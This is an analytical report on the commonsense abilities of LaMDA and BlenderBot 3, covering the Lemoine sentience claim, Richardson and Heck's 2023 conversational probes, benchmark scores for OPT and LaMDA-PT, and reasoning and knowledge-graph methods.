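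A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, replied that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and "lots of evidence against it". He added that such systems work by imitation. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reported that almost all researchers outside Google agreed that Lemoine was wrong. Max Kreminski, who studies computational media, pointed out that LaMDA's design lacked some key capabilities of human-like consciousness, and that the model's parameters presumably stayed fixed while people talked to it.

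The imitation argument seems the strongest of these, and Google's own experiments support it. Half of LaMDA's training data was dialogue from public forums, where people often write about their fears. A model that continues such text will tend to talk as they do, whether or not it feels anything. After Google gave LaMDA a single greeting in the voice of Mount Everest, 91% of its replies suited a mountain, so its statements about being a person are no better as evidence than the ones it made as a mountain.

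The fact-checking would not have stopped such statements either. Google told the groundedness raters not to count a speaker's claims about itself as factual claims, so "I am a person" could not have lowered LaMDA's score.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that nobody has precise, agreed criteria for deciding whether a system is conscious, so some uncertainty is reasonable. The imitation argument shows that Lemoine's transcripts are poor evidence that LaMDA was sentient, but it doesn't show that LaMDA wasn't.

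Thoppilan and colleagues had warned in January, five months before the story broke, that people might attribute a personality to systems like LaMDA. Shuster and colleagues similarly warned that BlenderBot 3 could appear sentient by mimicking messages that people had written. Both warnings also apply to common sense, because people who hear a fluent reply will naturally assume that the speaker knows what any fluent speaker would know.

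### Who could use them, and what became of them

Google restricted public access to LaMDA. Its executives had already refused to let the public try Meena because of concerns about safety and fairness, and the dispute over Lemoine's claim contributed to their decision not to release LaMDA either. In May 2022 Google presented a second version, LaMDA 2, along with AI Test Kitchen, an app that offered a few limited demonstrations. One of them turned a user's goal into a list of suggestions. Google's employees had access first, and the US public could sign up from August. A year later, Google removed the app from app stores and moved it to the web.

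The success of ChatGPT persuaded Google to release a public chatbot. Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened early access on 21 March. It later moved Bard to newer models and renamed it Gemini. Gemini therefore descends from a LaMDA product, but its behaviour is not evidence about LaMDA.

Meta was much more open. Besides running the public website, it let anyone download the parameters of BB3-3B and BB3-30B. It offered the parameters of BB3-175B on request to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial research labs. It also released the training code and a logbook of the fine-tuning. BlenderBot 3x followed in June 2023, and Meta built its later chatbots on Llama models instead of OPT.

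This difference in access still matters for checking old results. A researcher with a copy of BB3-3B or BB3-30B can switch off the search engine and safety filter, repeat a conversation, change one word and see how the replies differ. For LaMDA, people outside Google have only the published transcripts and whatever they saved from the app or the early months of Bard.

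## What did the commonsense probes of 2023 find?

At the end of their February 2023 survey, Richardson and Heck of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried out BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA. They had noted earlier in the survey that most benchmarks for common sense are quizzes, and that quiz results can mislead. They chatted with the systems instead, included remarks that clash with everyday knowledge, and printed the replies.

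Richardson and Heck printed eleven short conversations, counting each of four messages about running as one. Three are ordinary and serve as comparisons. The other eight each contain a remark that should make a listener stop. The table lists these eight, each with a reply a person might have given. The human reply about the fish is Richardson and Heck's suggestion, and the others are invented.

| Odd remark | Model named | What the model did | What a person might have said |
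|---|---|---|---|
| Met wife last year, after five years of marriage | BB3-175B | Carried on | "Last year? I thought you'd been married for five." |
| The fish ate the cat | BlenderBot 3, no size given | Carried on | "Wait, how does a fish eat a cat?" |
| Ran 0.01 miles yesterday | BB3-3B | Carried on | "Is that a typo?" |
| Ran 1,000 miles yesterday | BB3-3B | Carried on | "In one day?" |
| A nonsense sentence about lace | BB3-3B | Replied that it was not sure what the user meant | "Sorry, what?" |
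| The same sentence | LaMDA | Carried on | "Sorry, what?" |
| A talking dog | LaMDA | Carried on | "What does he say?" |
| A dog that paints when stressed | LaMDA | Expressed surprise, asked nothing | "How does he hold the brush?" |

### A musician, a fish and a runner

In the conversation with BB3-175B, the user was going to play live music the next day, and BB3-175B inferred that the user must be nervous. This is a good reply, and it shows that the model can use a commonsense fact, because nobody had mentioned that performing makes people nervous.

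The user then said that they had met their wife last year. BB3-175B did not object, and it asked how the show had gone yesterday. This reply contains two different mistakes, though Richardson and Heck describe it as a single decline in quality.

The silence about the marriage is a failure to object, but a person might also have noticed the problem and said nothing, since strangers don't usually question each other about their marriages.

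The question about the show is harder to excuse, because the user had said nothing odd about it. To avoid the mistake, BB3-175B only had to use what the user had said and the fact that an event planned for tomorrow has not happened yet. Politeness doesn't explain the question, and there was no joke or game for the model to join. This is the best evidence in the survey that something was wrong, and it comes from the largest version of BlenderBot 3 in an ordinary chat. It is less clear whether the mistake shows a lack of common sense or a failure to keep track of the conversation.

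Richardson and Heck most likely held this conversation on BlenderBot 3's public website, which they link to. To run BB3-175B themselves, they would have needed Meta's approval and, according to the project page by Shuster and colleagues, 384 GB of graphics processor memory. The website would have let them read the model's memory list, so they could probably have checked whether it included the marriage or the show, but they don't report whether it did.

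The fish remark has two versions that can be compared directly. When the user said their cat ate their fish, BlenderBot 3's first reply was reasonable, although Richardson and Heck note that it failed to understand "who did it". When the user said their fish ate their cat, BlenderBot 3 did not recognise the absurdity.

This probe mainly tests the ability to object, but a model could also fail at an earlier step. It first has to work out from the word order who ate whom, then compare this with what it knows about pet fish. BlenderBot 3 already had some trouble with the ordinary version, so the oddness of the second version may not be the only reason its replies were poor.

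Richardson and Heck think a person would probably ask for clarification, perhaps with "Don't you mean your cat ate your fish?" That sounds right for many people, but others would say "That must be some fish", which shows they have noticed the absurdity without asking anything.

The running messages separate the three abilities better than the other probes. In these messages, the user claimed to have run 0.01, 2, 10 or 1,000 miles the day before. BB3-3B's replies sounded more impressed by 10 miles than by 2, so the model seems to hold some information about how far people run and to use it in its replies. But it did not object to the absurd distances of 0.01 and 1,000 miles.

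Those two distances are odd in different ways. Running 1,000 miles in a day means averaging about 42 miles an hour, which is well above any sprinter's top speed. Almost anyone can run 0.01 miles, which is about 16 metres, so it is odd only that somebody would bother to report it. In Grice's account of conversation, listeners expect a remark to be worth making, and if it isn't, they look for a joke or a slip. A model might state the limits of human running correctly and still fail to identify the shorter run as odd.

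The nonsense sentence was "Here is lace. Do you pawn me able out of that?" It has no clear meaning, so it cannot conflict with a fact about the world. It tests whether a model will reply that it has not understood, which is part of the ability to object. BB3-3B replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, "but I do have a pawn shop."

Richardson and Heck count this reply as a success, which is fair, though the second half is nonsense too, since chatbots don't own pawn shops. If BB3-3B wrote it, the second half may be there because the program required replies of at least 20 tokens, and "I'm not sure what you mean by that" is too short. Since the model could express confusion here, a complete inability to do so doesn't explain why it expressed none about the 1,000 miles in the running messages.

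### A conversation with a tennis ball

Richardson and Heck could access LaMDA only through Google's AI Test Kitchen. Just one of the app's three demos was a dialogue in which users could write whatever they liked, and in it LaMDA played a tennis ball that wanted to chat about dogs.

Google (2022) described the demo as a conversation about "dogs and only dogs" that tested whether LaMDA would stay on topic when users tried to change the subject. Google had developed techniques to keep conversations on topic and filters for words and phrases that broke its policies. The app used the latest version of LaMDA at the time, but Google did not state its size. The probes therefore tested a newer version than the one in the January 2022 paper, with extra controls.

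When the user mentioned a talking dog, LaMDA continued as if this were normal. Richardson and Heck count this as a failure to notice nonsense. But the user was already talking to a tennis ball, so a talking dog fit the story. A person playing the ball would probably accept the dog too, because objecting would spoil the game. This conversation is therefore very weak evidence about LaMDA's common sense.

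Google had promoted LaMDA for this kind of play before. Engadget's *Google's LaMDA AI can have a 'natural' conversation* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed it on stage playing Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

A reporter for Gizmodo Australia used the same demo and tried to make LaMDA question its reality. It kept saying it was a tennis ball, though it couldn't describe how touching grass felt. Later the reporter got it to say it was a dog. Another possible explanation for its response to the talking dog, then, is that LaMDA agreed with whatever users told it, even when that contradicted its role. One playful session isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The reporter's first session also ended after five or six messages, so people testing LaMDA this way had little room for follow-up questions.

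The user told LaMDA that their dog liked to paint when he was stressed. LaMDA replied, "I didn't know dogs could paint!" It added that it wished it were more artistic, and that its lack of creativity sometimes made it sad. Richardson and Heck see some promise in this reply but criticize LaMDA for accepting an absurd claim as new information.

The reply suggests that LaMDA used the fact that dogs don't normally paint, since the surprise would make no sense otherwise. LaMDA did not then object or ask a question, but a polite person might say exactly the same thing. The remark is also less absurd than it seems, because some owners put paint on their dog's paws and let it walk across a canvas. The strange part is that a dog would take up painting to deal with stress. Careful judges could easily disagree about whether LaMDA passed.

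Richardson and Heck also tested LaMDA, which was speaking as the tennis ball and had just asked whether the user had ever wondered why dogs love to be scratched behind the ears. The user responded with the nonsensical lace sentence. LaMDA replied, "What a good question!" and explained that dogs have scent glands behind their ears, as if the user had asked the question.

Google's techniques for keeping the conversation on topic explain this reply better than role-play does, because a program playing a tennis ball could still say that it doesn't understand. A program that steers every stray remark back to dogs might do the same with a meaningless one. BB3-3B had no such restriction when it questioned the same sentence, so the difference between the two replies is weak evidence of which model understood more.

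### Was "BB3-3B" really BlenderBot 3?

There is also some doubt about which model Richardson and Heck tested under the name BB3-3B. They write that they got it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and they link to facebook/blenderbot-3B in a footnote. The evidence shows that the linked model is the first BlenderBot, from 2020.

Hugging Face's *Blenderbot*, the documentation for this type of model, attributes it to the paper that Roller and colleagues published in April 2020 and uses facebook/blenderbot-3B as the standard example of the design. The file history of Hugging Face's *blenderbot-3B* is consistent with this, as the first version of one settings file is from 11 August 2020, two years before Meta released BlenderBot 3.

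Meta could in principle have replaced the model's parameters later, but the file list in Hugging Face's *blenderbot-3B* indicates that it did not. The parameter file is about as old as the first upload, while several smaller files have changed since. It is 5.47 GB in size and stores each parameter in two bytes, which gives

$$\frac{5.47 \times 10^9}{2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^9$$

parameters. The first BlenderBot came in versions with 90M, 2.7B and 9.4B parameters, so this is the middle one. BB3-3B has about the same number of parameters, however, so the dates are the stronger evidence.

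On their project page for BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues instead direct users to get BB3-3B from the model collection of ParlAI, Meta's software for dialogue research. They do not mention Hugging Face, which had been slow to add new versions of BlenderBot before. In the forum thread *Adding Blenderbot 2.0 to Huggingface*, a user pointed out that the site had the original BlenderBot but not its successor.

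The "3B" in "blenderbot-3B" means three billion parameters, not the version number, so someone looking for the 3B version of BlenderBot 3 could reasonably mistake this model for it.

Richardson and Heck more likely ran the 2020 model, since their main text also names Hugging Face as the source, but they may have run the right model and given the wrong link. The lace sentence and all four running messages are therefore doubtful evidence about BlenderBot 3. The two conversations about the cat and the fish may also be affected, because Richardson and Heck don't state which size of model they used for them. The conversation about the marriage and the show is not affected, since they attribute it to the 175B model, and the first BlenderBot had no version of that size.

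If they did use the 2020 model, the confirmed evidence on BlenderBot 3 is a single conversation, or three counting the cat and the fish. The 2020 model, the first BlenderBot, had no search or long-term memory and, according to Hugging Face's documentation, could take in only 128 tokens by default. Its replies to the running messages would still be interesting, but they would be evidence about a much simpler system. The most encouraging result, a model's admission that it didn't understand the lace sentence, would also come from the oldest model tested instead of BlenderBot 3.

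Anyone with a suitable computer could check this, because both 3B models are free to download. BB3-3B uses beam search, which involves no random choices, so with web search switched off it should always give the same reply to the lace sentence. If that reply doesn't mention a pawn shop, the reply in the survey probably came from the older model. Nobody seems to have published such a check.

### How far the examples support the claims

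Richardson and Heck call their results preliminary observations that "do not constitute a thorough analysis or evaluation" and present them as a reason to do more research. They don't estimate how often either system fails or rank one above the other. They don't explain the failures, beyond noting that there is work to do on input unlike the models' training data.

Elsewhere, the survey makes stronger claims. According to a caption, remarks that violate common sense "often go undetected", although eight hand-picked conversations cannot show how often this happens. Earlier, the survey says that current approaches to dialogue "still lack the ability to perform commonsense reasoning" and that its case studies will demonstrate this. But its examples include a model that correctly inferred nervousness before a show. The examples support the weaker claim that these systems sometimes fail to use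 common sense or to object when something violates it.

A few hand-picked examples can show that a system can fail, but not whether the failure is typical. Richardson and Heck do not report how many remarks they tried, or whether they left out conversations in which the models did better. This matters especially for BB3-175B because it draws its words at random, so another attempt at the same conversation might have produced a question about the marriage, or a different mistake.

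For contrast, *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) reports commonsense violations in about 15–20% of chatbot replies across 400 conversations with four chatbots. That rate measures violations in the chatbots' own replies, so it doesn't show how often they would challenge a user who wrote something absurd.

Richardson and Heck also had no rule for scoring the replies. For the fish, they wanted the model to recognise the absurdity, preferably by asking for clarification. For the painting dog, the model showed some recognition but asked no question, and they counted the reply as partly promising and partly a failure. A rule written in advance would have had to settle how to score replies like this, as well as playful ones. "What does he say?" is a natural response to a talking dog, but someone could ask it whether they found the idea ridiculous or accepted it completely.

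The survey also contains no human replies to the same remarks, so we don't know how often people would object to them. Richardson and Heck chose remarks that they thought people would easily recognise as wrong, and people surely would recognise most of them. But people don't always object to an absurdity they recognise. Meena's partner, for example, went along with the joke about cows at college.

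This criticism is weakest against the question about yesterday's show. We don't need a survey of human behaviour to know that the question was a mistake, and no scoring rule would make it a good reply. That judgement also doesn't depend on LaMDA's role as a tennis ball or on which 3B model was used. The question is the best single example against BlenderBot 3.

### What came after the probes

No later study seems to have repeated these conversations. Seven months after the survey, its two authors and a colleague published *SYNDICOM* (Richardson, Sundar and Heck, 2023), which cites the survey's account of commonsense datasets but does not return to BlenderBot 3 or LaMDA. They instead built a set of about 19,700 short dialogues, each with one reply that makes sense and one that does not.

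The dialogues start from ATOMIC, a large collection of everyday inferences, for example that someone who makes music may seem talented. A program linked several inferences into an outline, and one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models turned the outline into a conversation. The same model then changed the final reply to mean the opposite. In one dialogue, after a speaker has refused a request, the sensible reply advises thinking before saying no, and the altered one advises thinking before saying yes.

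Two crowdworkers then commented on each altered reply. One wrote of the refusal, "The other person already said no." Such comments are real examples of how people describe a reply that makes no sense, whereas the survey had only imagined ones. They don't show how often people object in ordinary conversation, because the crowdworkers knew that an AI had generated the dialogues and were told to give feedback on the last line.

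Richardson and colleagues used this data to train models that criticise a faulty reply and write a better one. Human judges preferred their system's replies to ChatGPT's 56.5% of the time, but they were choosing the reply that seemed more human-like and natural, so they didn't rate common sense directly either. The errors are also all in the reply that the system has to repair, whereas in the probes the user said something absurd. A model trained this way could learn to correct its own errors but still accept a user's absurd statement, for example by offering condolences when told that the user's fish ate the cat.

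## Did the models lack common sense, or fail to use it?

A chatbot that offers condolences for a cat eaten by a fish may lack information about what pet fish eat, or it may have that information but not use it in its reply. More or better training text could fix the first problem, but the second requires a change in how the system produces replies.

Nobody seems to have published scores on standard commonsense tests for BlenderBot 3, or for LaMDA after its dialogue training. Researchers did test OPT and LaMDA-PT, the models the chatbots were built on, and those scores give a rough idea of how much common sense the chatbots had available.

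### Quiz scores for OPT and LaMDA-PT

The tests are multiple-choice quizzes. Each COPA question describes an event and gives two sentences, one of which is the more likely cause or result. If a man has broken his toe, for example, the cause is probably that he dropped a hammer on his foot, not that he had a hole in his sock. StoryCloze gives four sentences of a story and two possible endings, so a girl who studies all week might either pass her exam or decide that she hates the sea. PIQA questions are about choosing the better of two ways to do something practical, such as drying wet shoes with newspaper or with a damp towel. HellaSwag gives the start of a description, such as a man leaning a ladder against a house, and four possible continuations. WinoGrande is a large collection of questions modelled on Winograd schemas, like the one about the trophy and the suitcase.

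For these questions, a program puts each option in place, uses the model to calculate how probable the resulting text is, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write an answer itself.

Zhang and colleagues ran all five tests in the paper that introduced OPT, but showed the individual scores only in charts. *OPT-IML* (2022), a later paper from Meta, repeats most of the tests with the same wording and prints the numbers. The LaMDA-PT scores come from the 2021 paper by Wei and colleagues on instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Both models were tested with question wordings written for GPT-3, so their scores are roughly comparable. The figures for people are approximate and come from earlier studies. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the models were given no worked examples in the input.

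| Test | Chance | People | OPT-30B | OPT-175B | LaMDA-PT, 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 50 | 100 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | over 90 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 100 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 79.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 94 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 68.3 |

OPT-175B also scored 79.5% on PIQA, where people score about 95%. LaMDA-PT scored 57.0% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25% and people score about 96%. Small differences between scores in the table mean little, especially on COPA, which has only 100 questions.

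A score on a two-option test looks better than it is, because guessing earns half the marks. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. If $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess and $s$ is the score, then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

On WinoGrande, this correction gives 47% for OPT-175B and 37% for LaMDA-PT. It gives LaMDA-PT 43% on HellaSwag and 80% on COPA. Real models don't divide questions so neatly into known and unknown, but the correction gives a fairer picture. Both models had a good deal of common sense, but much less than people do.

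OPT-175B scored only 2 to 4 points higher than OPT-30B on each test in the table. So if BB3-175B converses much better than BB3-30B, a larger store of everyday facts is probably not the main reason.

None of these models is a chatbot that the public used. Dialogue training could have made the knowledge easier or harder to use. The table also gives no evidence about BB3-3B, which Meta built on a different model.

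### The same model with different wording

*OPT-IML* also tested OPT with wordings from PromptSource, a public collection that many researchers contributed to. The paper's own models, also called OPT-IML, are versions of OPT that Meta fine-tuned on about 1,500 tasks phrased as instructions. Meta kept StoryCloze and WinoGrande out of that training.

| Test and wording | OPT-175B | OPT-IML 175B |
|---|---|---|
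| StoryCloze, OPT's usual wording | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| StoryCloze, average of PromptSource wordings | 57.0 | 95.0 |
| WinoGrande, OPT's usual wording | 73.7 | 73.0 |
| WinoGrande, average of PromptSource wordings | 50.1 | 56.6 |

With the PromptSource wordings, OPT-175B did no better than chance on WinoGrande and only slightly better on StoryCloze, where it scored 57%, compared with 83% with the usual wording. Its parameters were the same both times, so it held the same information about the world. *OPT-IML* explains that the model did better with the usual wording because researchers had tuned that wording for good results, while PromptSource includes some poor wordings.

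This matters for the conversations with BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA because it shows on a large scale that a model can have the common sense it needs and still fail. An unfamiliar question hid most of OPT-175B's ability with stories, and a casual remark in a chat differs even more from the tuned wording than an awkward quiz question does.

Instruction tuning brought out the hidden ability. It raised the StoryCloze score by 38 points with the varied wordings but by less than half a point with the usual wording. If the training had mainly taught new facts about the world, we would expect both scores to rise. However, some of the training tasks may have taught relevant facts, and most of the gap on WinoGrande remained, so easier access to existing knowledge can't explain everything.

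The same paper includes a small test of conversation based on Blended Skill Talk, a collection of chats between people. The test measures how closely the model's reply matches the words the person wrote. OPT-175B scored 15.0 out of 100, and OPT-IML scored 16.3. This is a crude measure, because a good reply can share few words with the original, but the scores give no sign that the large improvement on quizzes carried over to chat.

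Wei and colleagues had done a similar experiment with LaMDA-PT. They fine-tuned it on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, leaving out the commonsense datasets when they were going to test it on common sense. The resulting model, FLAN, scored 92.2% on StoryCloze, up from LaMDA-PT's 79.5%. On COPA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, its scores were within about a point of LaMDA-PT's. They suggest that instructions are redundant in tests where a model only has to finish a text, since it already learned to do that in pre-training.

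### Why a quiz can mislead

The wording of the options sometimes reveals the answer. A question from CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to go "to where the people were". The options are a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. A program could pick "populated areas" just because "populated" is close in meaning to "people", without any information about where people gather.

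*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes the question with a line of reasoning written as an example for models to follow. According to this example, race tracks don't have a lot of people. They do on race days, so even the example reaches the right option through a false statement. Because only the chosen option is scored, this answer would get the same score as one with sound reasoning. The options themselves may also contain clues, which researchers can check for by removing the question and seeing whether a model still beats chance.

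Test questions can also leak into the training text. To check for this, Wei and colleagues (2021) searched LaMDA-PT's pre-training data for runs of about 13 words from each test. They found almost no overlap with WinoGrande (2 of 1,267 questions) but much more with PIQA, where 93 of the 1,838 questions had both the problem and its solution in the training text. FLAN's score was slightly lower on the PIQA questions without overlap. Leakage therefore probably inflated some scores a little, but it can't account for most of LaMDA-PT's correct answers.

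The scoring method can also lower a model's score. When a program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", "no" can receive a higher probability even though agreement is more likely overall, because the model may have spread its probability over many ways of agreeing, such as "of course" and "definitely". Wei and colleagues list the permitted answers in FLAN's input to reduce this problem.

The most important limitation for conversation is that a quiz question makes it clear that there is something to work out. Richardson and Heck wanted the chatbots to notice an absurd remark without being asked. In the chain-of-thought paper's closest test to this, the model has to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, for example that João Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. Moutinho plays soccer and the screen pass belongs to American football, so the sentence clashes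 with what sports fans know, much as the fish remark clashes with what everyone knows. But the model is still asked whether the sentence is plausible, while in a conversation it would first have to raise that question itself.

### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and play

The failures in the 2023 conversations have three main possible explanations. The model may have lacked reliable information about the relevant fact. It may have had the information but not learned in training to use it to object. Or it may have been continuing what looked like a joke or a story.

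The scores on WinoGrande make it plausible that the models lacked knowledge of difficult facts. That explanation is much less plausible for the remarks that Richardson and Heck used, because they chose violations that people would easily detect. It is even less plausible for BlenderBot 3's question about how tomorrow's show had gone yesterday, since a model that can pick the right ending for most short stories has surely learned that tomorrow comes after yesterday. LaMDA's surprised reply about a dog that could paint also suggests that the model had learned that dogs don't normally paint.

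Training like this would naturally produce models that have common sense but don't use it. The fine-tuning conversations included many examples of sympathy after a pet's death, but probably few impossible claims, and so few examples of someone objecting to one. A sympathetic reply is therefore likely after almost any message in which a cat dies, even if the stated cause is impossible.

This is hard to distinguish from play, because the training text also includes jokes and fiction. Suppose that 70% of people on a forum would joke back if someone wrote that a fish had eaten the cat. A model that predicted human replies perfectly and drew one at random would also joke back 70% of the time, accepting the absurd remark without lacking any knowledge. This explanation fits the talking dog best, since LaMDA was already speaking as a tennis ball, but it doesn't fit the question about the show, where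 there was no joke to continue.

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the conversation.

| Change | Missing knowledge | Unused knowledge | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly whether a pet fish could eat a cat | Unreliable answers | Right answer | Right answer |
| Put the relevant fact in the input | More objections | Little change | Little change |
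| Have the model write out what follows from the remark before it replies | Little change | More objections | Little change |
| Make clear that the remark is serious | Little change | Little change | More objections |

More than one explanation can be true of the same system. For a model to object, it has to hold the relevant fact, apply it to the remark, and continue the conversation as a serious one. Suppose that the probabilities of these steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The model then objects in

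$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 28\%$$

of cases. Perfect knowledge would raise this only to 35%, while always applying the knowledge would raise it to 56%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a system could score well on quizzes, rarely object in conversation, and gain little from more facts.

A more specific reason why BlenderBot 3 might not use its knowledge is that none of the modules Meta describes compares a new memory with the stored ones. Its memory list could therefore hold both "I have been married for five years" and "I met my wife last year." This is an inference from the published design.

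The missing comparison probably didn't cause that failure, because the conversation was short enough for both remarks to remain in the input. In a much longer conversation, the first remark might remain only as a stored sentence. BlenderBot 3 could then detect the conflict only if the memory module picked that sentence. The module relies on shared words, and a sentence about being married may share very few with a reply about meeting a wife.

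### Reasoning before the answer

If a model holds a fact but doesn't apply it, it should do better when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Google's researchers tried this with LaMDA's pre-trained model, using a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The input contains a few example questions, each answered with its reasoning written out, and the model follows the pattern. For example, a model asked whether a pear would sink in water should first write that a pear is less dense than water and would float, and then answer no.

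The method adds no training. The worked examples show the model how to lay out an answer, but they contain few facts that would help with the next question, so any improvement must come mostly from what the model had already learned. Wei and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that LaMDA did better on all five of their commonsense tests, including the one about sport, when it reasoned before answering.

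In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write 40 separate lines of reasoning for each question, drawing the words at random, and took the most common final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The question about the pear comes from StrategyQA.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, one line of reasoning | CommonsenseQA, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, one line of reasoning | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
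|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| LaMDA-PT, 137B | 57.9 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3, older version | 46.6 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3, newer version | 79.0 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| PaLM, 540B | 79.0 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

The vote among 40 answers raised LaMDA-PT's score on CommonsenseQA by 5.2 points. On those extra questions, a single attempt gave a wrong answer even though the right one won the vote. This is direct evidence that LaMDA-PT had knowledge it did not use, and it also shows how much a single example can depend on chance.

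Missing knowledge is still the more likely explanation for much of what LaMDA-PT got wrong even with the vote. It scored far below the roughly 89% that people score on CommonsenseQA, and PaLM, a larger Google model, did much better with the same prompts. Size doesn't explain all the differences between models, though. Wang and colleagues describe both versions of GPT-3 as 175B models, and the newer one beat the older by over 32 points on CommonsenseQA with a single line of reasoning. OPT-175B has the same number of parameters, so it probably wasn't close to the limit for a model of its size. Better-trained models probably both hold more facts and use them more reliably, but these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

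Wei and colleagues also used school arithmetic to test why reasoning helps. In one variation, LaMDA wrote only a row of dots before its answer, which gave it the same extra computation without the reasoning. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. If the worked examples helped only by making the model recall relevant knowledge, this second variation should have helped too. Neither variation did noticeably better than answering directly, so the benefit seems to come from writing out intermediate steps that the model can use to reach its answer.

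If the same is true of conversation, BB3-175B might have avoided its mistake about the show by first writing a sentence such as "The show is tomorrow, so it has not happened yet." None of its modules writes down such conclusions.

But writing out more steps doesn't help a model that has misread the question. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers to arithmetic problems and found that 54% contained major errors in understanding or coherence, while the rest were nearly right. Reasoning before answering also made the smaller versions of LaMDA worse at arithmetic. On one test, the 8B version's score fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, while the 137B version's rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. BB3-3B is well below the size at which the method began to help.

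Voting would be harder to use in a chatbot because it requires a fixed set of answers, though Wang and colleagues suggest extending it to longer texts by checking whether they agree or contradict one another. This check could reject one of LaMDA's 16 candidate replies for putting the show in the past if most of the others put it in the future. But if only one of the 16 cast doubt on the story about the fish, a vote would remove the best reply.

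A simpler method, choosing the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability, doesn't work well either. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM gave similar probabilities to its right and wrong lines of reasoning. They think this is why researchers, including LaMDA's developers, trained models separately to rate answers.

### Supplying common sense from outside

If the models lack the knowledge, supplying it should help. Richardson and Heck describe many attempts to do this with knowledge graphs, which are databases of short linked facts such as "missed the bus" causes "late". The two most commonly used are ConceptNet and ATOMIC. An early system from 2018 searched ConceptNet for facts that shared words with the user's message and used them to choose a reply. Think Before You Speak, from 2021, finds relevant facts in ConceptNet, turns them into ordinary sentences, and uses those sentences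 to write its reply.

A fixed database has gaps and can be slow to search. COMET, a transformer from 2019, avoids both problems by generating new facts. It was trained on ConceptNet and ATOMIC, so it can produce plausible inferences about events that neither contains.

These additions seem more likely to help a model respond with sympathy than question an absurd remark. ATOMIC's inferences include how people will feel after an event. If a user said a fish ate their cat, a model trained on such inferences would probably infer that the user is sad, which is true if the event happened but doesn't help the model question whether it did. A search for shared words would retrieve the same facts for "my fish ate my cat" and "my cat ate my fish", because both contain the same words. The system would still have to compare those facts with the message. These are inferences from how the methods work,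 and Richardson and Heck report no test of the methods on absurd remarks.

Gangi Reddy, Bai and colleagues (2023) included BlenderBot 3 in a test of added common sense, in *Social Commonsense-Guided Search Query Generation for Open-Domain Knowledge-Powered Conversations*. They studied moments when the user doesn't ask for anything. For example, if a user mentions having seen the horror film *The Conjuring*, a good conversation partner might bring up its reviews, even though the user didn't mention them.

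Their system first identifies the topic. Cosmo, a 3B model trained on invented conversations based on ATOMIC, then drafts a reply that the user never sees. A version of Google's Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, turns this draft into a search query. ChatGPT writes the final reply from the search results, whichever system wrote the query.

Four students of language processing rated queries and replies for 200 such moments from recorded conversations. The table gives their average ratings, where higher is better.

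| Who wrote the query | Relevance of query | Specificity of query | Engagement of final reply | Coherence of final reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No query | – | – | 2.71 | 3.11 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.13 | 2.29 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Flan-T5 without Cosmo | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.92 |
| Flan-T5 with Cosmo | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Flan-T5 with Cosmo, after fine-tuning | 4.16 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.10 |

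Both versions that used Cosmo wrote significantly better queries than BlenderBot 3, but the added common sense accounts for only part of the difference. Replacing BlenderBot 3 with Flan-T5 raised specificity by 0.92, and adding Cosmo raised it by another 0.30. Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples labelled by ChatGPT then added 0.54. The final replies improved less, and the paper marks none of the differences in their human ratings as statistically significant. ChatGPT without any search gave the most coherent replies.

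Gangi Reddy and colleagues also tried larger versions of Flan-T5 as the query writer, while Cosmo continued to supply the drafts. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred queries written with Cosmo's help in 53.5% of cases for the Large version and 67.5% for the largest. The common sense Cosmo supplied was almost useless to the Large version, which couldn't follow it up. We would expect this if the main problem is using common sense rather than having it, although the study concerns choosing a topic and includes no absurd statements.

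KEAR, a much smaller system than LaMDA-PT, answers quiz questions with the help of facts it retrieves from ConceptNet and other sources. Its developers also trained it on CommonsenseQA's own practice questions. Wang and colleagues list its score as 91.2%, well above LaMDA-PT's 63.1%. The practice questions must have contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. But KEAR does show that a system can reach human level on a commonsense quiz without being able to hold a conversation.

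### Training on people's judgements

Preference training adjusts a model to write replies that people rate more highly. It adds few facts about the world, so it is a reasonable test of whether a model can make better use of the facts it has. The closest case among these systems is BlenderBot 3x, which was trained on good and bad replies. Crowdworkers found it nonsensical less often than BlenderBot 3. Both were built on OPT-175B, so the result fits the explanation that BlenderBot 3 had knowledge it failed to use.

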